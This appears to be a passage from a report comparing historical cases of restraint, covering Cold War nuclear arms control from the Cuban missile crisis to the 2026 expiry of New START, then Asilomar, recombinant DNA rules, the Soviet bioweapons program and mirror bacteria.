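By 1962, both superpowers had the hydrogen bombs that Fermi and Rabi had hoped nobody would build. That October, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. The crisis ended on October 28, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

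Within ten months of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. This is the best example for the view that shared fear makes rivals hold back.

### From the crisis to the test ban

In a private letter on October 26, Khrushchev told Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with a "knot of war" in it, and might soon tie it too tight for anyone to undo. He warned that "reciprocal extermination" would begin if people did not show wisdom. He also wrote that Kennedy seemed anxious for the fate of the world too (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Each man now had some evidence that his rival was frightened, whereas neither side had much in 1946.

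Khrushchev was also bargaining in the same letter. He insisted that the missiles were purely defensive and asked for a promise not to invade Cuba. But his decision to give up the missiles two days later, which infuriated his Cuban ally Fidel Castro, is better evidence of fear than anything he wrote.

The danger was greater than either leader knew. Kennedy's defense secretary told him there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), there were actually 43,000 combat troops, some within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo and armed with nuclear cruise missiles.

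Khrushchev and Kennedy both turned to arms control at once. Khrushchev suggested in an October 27 letter, published online by the University of Groningen, that settling the Cuban crisis could make a test ban easier to agree on. Kennedy replied the next day that they might make real progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger", words reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *239. Editorial Note*.

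The hotline and the test ban had both been discussed before the crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) notes an unsuccessful proposal for a hotline in 1958. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, both governments suggested better communication between leaders in the spring and summer of 1962, but the Soviets offered it only as part of a plan for general disarmament. Khrushchev was discussing a test ban a month before the crisis, according to the U.S. State Department's *241. Editorial Note*.

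During the crisis, letters between the two leaders sometimes took many hours to arrive. In December, the United States proposed a hotline as a separate measure, and the two sides signed an agreement on June 20, 1963. The hotline was useful, but neither government gave up a weapon or a plan for it, so it doesn't count as restraint in the sense used here.

A test ban would require larger concessions, and Kennedy and Khrushchev soon got stuck on how to verify it. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy asked for eight to ten visits a year. Khrushchev offered two or three and said he considered even those unnecessary. The Americans later came down to seven. Both leaders had just been through the missile crisis and agreed that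 war would be a catastrophe, but they could not settle a difference of a few visits a year.

Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University. He warned in *American University Commencement* (1963) that a total war would destroy everything both countries had built "in the first 24 hours". He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. He also said that hostile nations could be relied on to keep only treaties that served their own interest. According to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

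The negotiators then avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance, so neither had to let inspectors in. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963.

Soviet responses to test ban offers before and after the crisis provide a fairly good comparison. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and the Soviets refused. Eleven months later, Khrushchev accepted a ban covering the same three environments. Fear from the crisis may explain the change, but by then both countries had also completed enormous series of tests, the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout in milk, and the Soviet quarrel with China had become public. Kennedy also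 hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The crisis probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

### What the superpowers went on building

The treaty moved testing underground without stopping it. To win votes in the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests, and the United States carried out about 700 of its 1,030 tests after signing. The Soviet Union meanwhile built up its arsenal until it exceeded the American one. The American stockpile numbers below are official, while the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

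| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1970 | 39 | 16 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 14 | 24 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1986 | 14 | 0 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had about 29,000 nuclear warheads between them during the Cuban missile crisis, and about 63,000 in 1986, when the world total peaked. The Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests in 1986 because of a unilateral pause, which the United States did not join.

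Some of this build-up may have been a response to the crisis. Khrushchev had backed down partly because the United States had far more weapons that could reach its enemy. Soon afterward, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American counterpart, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." The Soviets had begun some of their missile programs before 1962, so Cuba can't explain all of the growth. But Kuznetsov's remark shows that people could learn from one crisis both to avoid another and to be better armed if it came.

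Fear seems to have restrained what the superpowers did with their weapons much more than how many they built. The same was true of the players in Abbink, Dong and Huang's arms-race experiment.

### What frightened leaders learn

The political scientist Michael Cohen argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) that countries with new nuclear weapons go through a short, dangerous period followed by a longer, calmer one. The four years after 1959, when the Soviet Union became able to hit the United States with nuclear missiles, were the most dangerous of the Cold War. By 1963, Soviet challenges over Berlin and Cuba had declined substantially.

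The explanation depends on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A leader who has made nuclear threats and gotten away with them easily remembers that success, and makes more threats. After a crisis in which nuclear war seemed imminent, the same leader can easily imagine disaster. NIICE's *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, a review of Cohen's book on the subject, summarizes the result: proliferation is dangerous while leaders think nuclear assertiveness is safe, and becomes safer once they learn that assertiveness is dangerous.

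In *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?* (2017), Cohen predicts that fear will moderate a leader if he believes he has some control over whether the disaster happens. Castro's behavior in 1962 suggests what can happen when a leader lacks that belief. On the day Khrushchev wrote about the knot of war, Castro, expecting an American attack within days, urged him to answer an invasion with a nuclear strike on the United States. Khrushchev could end the crisis by removing his missiles, but Castro had no comparable concession to offer.

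Joseph Nye, another political scientist, gave a broader account of nuclear learning in 1987. He distinguished simple learning, in which people find better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which they change the goals. A government learns in the simple sense when it builds a hotline to manage its threats more safely, and in the complex sense when it decides that its own security depends partly on its rival's. Nye found that the superpowers had come to share a good deal of knowledge about how destructive nuclear weapons were, how accidents might start a war, and why it was dangerous for more countries to have them. They shared much less understanding of what forces each side needed, and the arms race continued roughly where this understanding was missing.

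Nye's account can also explain how a lesson lasts after the person who learned it is gone. Kennedy was dead by the end of 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. If restraint had depended only on the two leaders' memory of their own fear, it should have faded quickly after they left. The hotline and the test ban survived because officials, habits and a treaty remained.

Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* draws its evidence from very few leaders. Its table of contents lists one chapter on the Soviet Union, one on Pakistan, and one on Kennedy, Nixon, Mao and the Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. All of these leaders survived their crises, and each had other reasons to calm down afterward. Khrushchev, for instance, had less need to threaten West Berlin once the Berlin Wall had stopped East Germans from leaving through the city.

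Fear also does not easily explain the timing of détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s. The SALT talks on limiting long-range weapons began in 1969, seven years after the crisis. By then, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. The Americans wanted to stop the Soviet number from rising, the Soviets wanted recognition as equals, and both wanted to avoid paying for huge missile defenses. The first agreements, in 1972, restricted those defenses and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit the number of warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on a single missile.

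### The second scare

Relations were bad again by 1983. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. In November, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some of their aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might unknowingly have placed relations "on a hair trigger". Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever seriously expected an attack.

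Several things shook President Ronald Reagan that autumn. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On November 18, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He had assumed they knew America was no threat to them. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about shared interests.

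That speech came 14 months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so he can't have caused the change. Fear is a plausible cause, but so are the coming election and Reagan's confidence that he had rebuilt American strength. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years.

In December 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues described a new danger, nuclear winter, in *Science*. They reported that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and bring freezing temperatures to the middle of continents for months. If they were right, a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the victim never fired back, so there would be much less to gain from striking first.

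People mostly took the nuclear winter studies as support for what they already wanted. Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a 1985 interview as a reason to think that nobody could win a nuclear war. The Pentagon said that year that the studies required no change in strategy and supported its existing plans, including missile defense. Other scientists soon calculated a milder, though still dangerous, cooling. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act, but he was looking back after more than a decade.

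Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, in Iceland, in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Both wanted to escape the danger of nuclear war, but they could not agree on missile defense. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on it to laboratories for ten years, because a shield could let the United States strike first without fear of retaliation. Reagan refused, because he saw the shield as protection in case somebody cheated.

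Gorbachev dropped this condition for medium-range missiles in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets showed restraint by destroying 1,846 missiles, more than twice the Americans' 846.

Fear alone is a poor explanation for the Soviet concessions. Soviet leaders were probably most afraid in 1983, yet that November Yuri Andropov's government walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles as new American ones arrived in Europe. Andropov mainly feared an American attack. Gorbachev worried more about a war that neither side wanted, especially after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant showed what even a little fallout could do.

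Economic pressure also explains only part of it. The military was consuming an enormous share of a stagnant economy, and the price of Soviet oil exports collapsed in 1986. But Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, had faced much the same stagnation, and scrapping medium-range missiles saved little money. Gorbachev needed calmer relations abroad to reform the economy at home, and he believed that the Soviet Union could not be secure while the United States felt threatened. Without that belief, a Soviet leader might have responded to more fear or poverty as Andropov had.

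*The Nuclear Seduction*, a book on the politics of the arms race, dismisses treaties like this one as mainly a way for leaders to look responsible, since the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries. This argument is right about the damage a war would do but less convincing about the risk of war, because missiles that can hit their targets within minutes give a frightened government little time to check whether an alarm is false.

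### Why the agreements held

Satellites solved part of the verification problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos and submarines from space. In the SALT agreements, they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on trucks, which are easier to hide, so it also gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases and to station inspectors outside a missile factory for 13 years. Gorbachev accepted these inspections, although disagreement over far less intrusive ones had prevented a comprehensive test ban in 1963.

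Large arsenals also reduced the benefit of cheating. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a dozen could dominate everyone else, but a dozen more hardly matter when each side already has thousands. And because the two arsenals were roughly equal, neither government had to tell its generals that it had agreed to be weaker.

Most importantly, each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, because it had missiles in hardened silos and in submarines very hard to find. In 1963, Kennedy cited such "relatively invulnerable" forces as a reason total war made no sense. These forces removed most of the advantage of striking first, which, as Tan points out, is the main difference between nuclear deterrence and an AI race. A country that discovered a violation also had time to protest, investigate and respond, because it could still defend itself.

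These conditions made restraint safe for governments that wanted it, but could not keep governments from changing their minds. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Verification had revealed the problem, but nobody could force Russia to fix it.

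### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. American officials judged that Russia stayed close to the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

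In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the U.S. government never formally answered. In January, Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," as quoted by Sasipornkarn (2026) in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

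The United Nations and the leaders of the United States, Russia and China still acknowledged the danger. The UN warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades, according to Sobhan (2026) in *New START*. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had gone further in 2022 by also endorsing the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

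Each government's view of its rivals had changed. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several. China has more than 600 warheads and is on pace for over 1,000 by 2030, but it refuses to join talks on reductions while the United States and Russia have several times as many. Both positions make some sense. An American president who accepts a limit with Russia may worry about facing both rivals at once, while a Chinese leader who accepts one now may be agreeing to permanent inferiority. All three governments can dread a nuclear war and still disagree about who should limit its arsenal.

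The lapse also fits Cohen's theory, since none of the three leaders has been through anything like October 1962. But the leaders who signed New START in 2010 hadn't either, so a frightening experience can't be necessary for an agreement.

The end of the limits hasn't yet led to a rush to exceed them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, but it thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because the work would be slow and expensive. In August, the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a mission that requires more weapons whenever the enemy builds more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this could help avoid a race in long-range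 weapons. But the guidance would also rely more on the threat to use smaller nuclear weapons.

Without shared data and inspections, however, each side has to guess more about what the other is doing. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. By the latest counts they have 659, 540 and about 492, so none of them would have to scrap anything, and satellites could check the totals without inspectors. The pledge wouldn't limit warheads, and Lewis presents it only as a way to allow more time for talks. A Kremlin spokesman said in September that talks with the United States should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). By December, the United States had not begun negotiations with either Russia or China.

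## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar meeting, the insulin race and Soviet weapons

Physicists could advise on nuclear weapons, but governments decided whether to build them. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists had a chance to restrain their own work before governments took much interest in it. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They feared that the bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut, might escape and spread cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

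### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that fall. No rule required the delay, and it came soon after the call, so fear of the consequences probably caused it.

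Other scientists put more weight on getting results. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and headed the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent them the next month. NIH later made recipients sign a promise to be careful, and some researchers broke it.

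By 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had made gene splicing much easier. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists soon asked for materials to do the kind of tumor-virus work Berg had given up. His restraint would achieve little if someone else did the experiment.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

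The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Universal compliance is hard to prove because nobody inspected laboratories, but there is evidence of compliance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments of the first type that he had already begun. The French government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grants.

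The 1974 letter had the backing of the US National Academy of Sciences, unlike Szilard's failed 1939 plan for secrecy among physicists. Its eleven signers included Boyer and Cohen, who were better placed than almost anyone to do the experiments they were asking others to put off. The pause came in peacetime and lasted only seven months.

Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, which also helped the moratorium hold. Anyone who broke it would eventually have had to reveal the violation to benefit, so publication partly replaced the inspections used in arms treaties.

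### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether to end the pause. About 90 were Americans, and the rest came from 12 other countries. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

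| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological harm | Gloves, low air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria |
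| High | Possible severe disease or ecological harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. These bacteria were an important addition to gloves and air locks. Participants at the Asilomar meeting also put off some experiments entirely, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

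Unlike the moratorium, these rules let scientists do most of what they wanted, but more slowly and in more expensive laboratories. Because the rules depended on estimates of danger, scientists could also relax them if they learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

The scientists had other reasons to agree besides fear of an epidemic. On the last evening, lawyers told them about liability for accidents and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up controlling their research. Fredrickson, who became NIH's director later that year, writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks they accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

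Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson had come to think the work should go ahead without the proposed categories of restriction, while Cohen objected to approving a statement whose final wording he had not seen.

### Why laboratories obeyed

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, although other federal agencies later adopted them. The US Commerce Department's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* confirms that they had no legal effect on private research. Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to companies but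 never passed one.

Universities still had a strong reason to comply, because their biologists depended on federal money. Even a scientist who thought the dangers were imaginary could lose a grant by ignoring the rules. Compliance after 1976 is therefore weaker evidence of fear than Berg's decision in 1971.

The scientists soon lowered their estimate of the danger. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Researchers also discovered that animal genes have interruptions that bacteria can't process, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to do anything in a bacterium. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Many of the scientists who wanted looser rules also wanted to get on with their own experiments, but the new evidence supported loosening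 them.

### Three teams and one hormone

The race for insulin tested the rules while the strict version was still in force. Diabetics were taking insulin from pigs and cattle, and bacteria carrying the right gene could make human insulin in large quantities. The main competitors were William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF, Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976.

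In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene. He had inserted it into bacteria using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that NIH had not yet certified. On March 19, he destroyed the bacteria on Rutter's advice. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on April 18. The second plasmid was less safe than the first, so complying with the guidelines slightly increased the danger.

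Rutter and Goodman announced the success on May 23 without mentioning the first attempt. In October, *DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that UC scientists had admitted breaking the rules, and that other researchers were asking how they had finished so quickly. A Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The NIH officials responsible for the guidelines had learned of the breach only when a *Science* reporter called. The scientists then had to explain themselves at a Senate hearing.

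The UCSF team lost something by destroying its clones, but it could presumably still use what it had learned from making them. According to The Harvard Crimson, the original experiment created no hazard. The episode shows how competition can weaken compliance with a rule, but nobody at UCSF seems to have thought they were risking a catastrophe to win.

The Harvard team had more trouble with the rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted riskier recombinant DNA research for several months from July 1976. To clone the human insulin gene, Gilbert's team then needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In September 1978, they went to Porton Down in England, where the British government had once developed germ weapons. After weeks of work behind air locks, they found they had cloned rat insulin, because rat DNA had contaminated their samples.

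Genentech needed no such laboratory because its partners at City of Hope, a medical center near Los Angeles, built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The guidelines were especially strict about DNA from humans and other primates, which might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Synthetic DNA had no such viruses, so the team could work with much lighter precautions. Genentech announced on September 6, 1978, that bacteria had made human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly brought it to market in the early 1980s, and its scientist Irving Johnson called it the technology's first commercial health product.

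*Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) cautions against treating the insulin work as a simple race, because Genentech and the university teams had different goals. Genentech mainly needed a product it could sell. The university scientists also wanted to learn how genes work, and copying the natural gene would teach them more about that.

The guidelines didn't stop the competition, but they made it easier to use a method that avoided the feared hazard. Genentech could use the safer method without slowing down, which is very different from asking a leading company to give up its lead. The guidelines would have faced a harder test if the riskiest method had also been the fastest.

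### What the meeting left out

Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly, asking how to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory but not whether anyone should make them, who would profit, or what an army might do with them. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues that the organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support NIH's earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls.

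The public had no real part in the meeting either. Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking the scientists to continue the moratorium until others could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) writes that Asilomar's main legacy was this model of scientific self-regulation, which many still hold up as an example.

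Cobb reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and UCSF had secretly sought a patent on the gene-splicing technique. At least one organizer knew about the application and kept quiet, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Cobb thinks that if the news had gotten out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. The patents eventually earned the universities about $255 million.

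The best defense of the narrow agenda is that it produced an agreement. In 2025, 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss a much broader range of questions and published 27 separate statements, each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Sheldon Krimsky, one of the main critics of the 1975 meeting, admitted that inviting more kinds of people would have risked losing control of the issues.

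The defense works less well for weapons. The organizers could assume that everyone at the meeting wanted to prevent an accidental epidemic. But some governments might want to make diseases deadlier, and the Soviet government had decided to try before the meeting took place.

### The Soviet program

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons program on November 25, 1969. The United States destroyed its stockpile without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. It gave up little, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

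Britain then proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the British draft banned research on such weapons and included on-site verification, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

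The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own germ weapons program at the end of 1971, months before it signed the treaty banning such weapons. The program grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Some of the factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of receiving an order.

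Soviet scientists used the new genetics to look for bacteria and viruses that could survive antibiotics, get around vaccines or otherwise serve the military better than natural strains. They made less progress than they had hoped. By 1990, the program had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, but its stockpiles still contained only conventional strains.

Knowing how dangerous the germs were did not stop the Soviet program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and the program continued. Soviet planners were thinking about what the weapons would do to an enemy, and do not seem to have regarded germ warfare as a disaster that both sides would share. Their delivery systems could reach Europe and China but not the American mainland outside Alaska.

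### Did the Soviets think the Americans were cheating?

American disinformation gave the Soviets reason to doubt that the United States had given up biological weapons. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed them false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological program, they used a double agent to suggest that it was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

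Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, suggested that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, in a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In its summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists wrote more cautiously that the false reports may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped.

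Two years after the book appeared, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgments could be right, since a false report might have encouraged the Soviets to make more anthrax without being the reason they broke the treaty. But researchers have found no mention of the deception in the Soviet documents they have seen, and the documents that could settle the matter remain secret.

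Soviet spies looked for the supposed American program for more than twenty years and never found it. The Soviets kept their own program anyway, which suggests that they had other reasons for it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to one. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin's government had crippled research in genetics, and biologists who wanted to catch up "played the military card," promising weapons to get money for genetic engineering.

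The treaty's lack of verification did damage whichever explanation is right. The Americans had no formal way to prove they had stopped if the Soviets sincerely suspected them, and the Soviets could easily hide their weapons if they simply wanted them. Satellites could count missile silos for the SALT agreements, but a factory that makes germ weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines.

Inspectors might not have solved the problem, because the same equipment and skills serve both peaceful and military purposes. Western governments first learned about the program in detail after the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had accepted inspections of his missile bases, repeatedly denied to American and British leaders that the program existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it.

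### The Soviet delegates at Asilomar

Five Soviet scientists attended the 1975 meeting. Alexander Bayev, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrei Mirzabekov came from the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow, and Mikhail Kolosov and Yuri Berlin came from the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry. Bayev told the meeting that the delegation agreed with the consensus, and left the impression that Soviet molecular biology was lagging.

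Cobb states that the delegates were involved in the secret weapons program, but he gives no evidence in his essay on the anniversary meeting. The Shemyakin Institute's link to the program is clearer. Its director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed biological weapons. According to the Wikipedia entry *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, he also sat on the secret council that steered the program and used the military potential of the new biology to win money for research.

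So at least two of the delegates worked for one of the program's main promoters. That doesn't establish what they themselves knew or did, and the case against the other three is weaker still. All five could have sincerely supported rules against laboratory accidents, because even a government that plans to use dangerous microbes as weapons has good reason to keep them from infecting its own scientists.

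### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

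The 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell. Like Berg, she gave up her own research. She did so after studying the risks, which suggests that the danger was the reason.

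However, the goal she gave up was distant. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The most promising near-term benefit is in medicine, because the body breaks down mirror-image drugs more slowly than ordinary ones. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a living mirror organism. A mirror bacterium might eventually make larger ones more cheaply, but that benefit is small compared with the possible harm, which would affect whoever built it as well as everyone else.

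This is close to the easiest case for restraint in the games described earlier, because no team is about to finish and it is hard to see how a company or government could gain a lasting advantage by being first. The support for restraint is still impressive. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes an interview in which John Glass said that almost everyone agreed. Glass is a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, which has built some of the most advanced synthetic cells.

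Even if scientists agree on the final step, they still have to decide what to do about the earlier ones. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing to ban or heavily restrict research that could lead to mirror organisms. Mirror enzymes are useful in themselves, and a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would be too, but both would also bring a mirror cell closer. A laboratory that did not make them would give up a benefit now to reduce a danger that may be decades away, and it would have to trust other laboratories to do the same.

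## Pandemics: paused experiments, vaccine buying and the WHO agreement

The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 had already made the viruses that other people feared, whereas nobody is close to making mirror bacteria. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though it did not spread between humans. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

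### A pause by people who thought the work was safe

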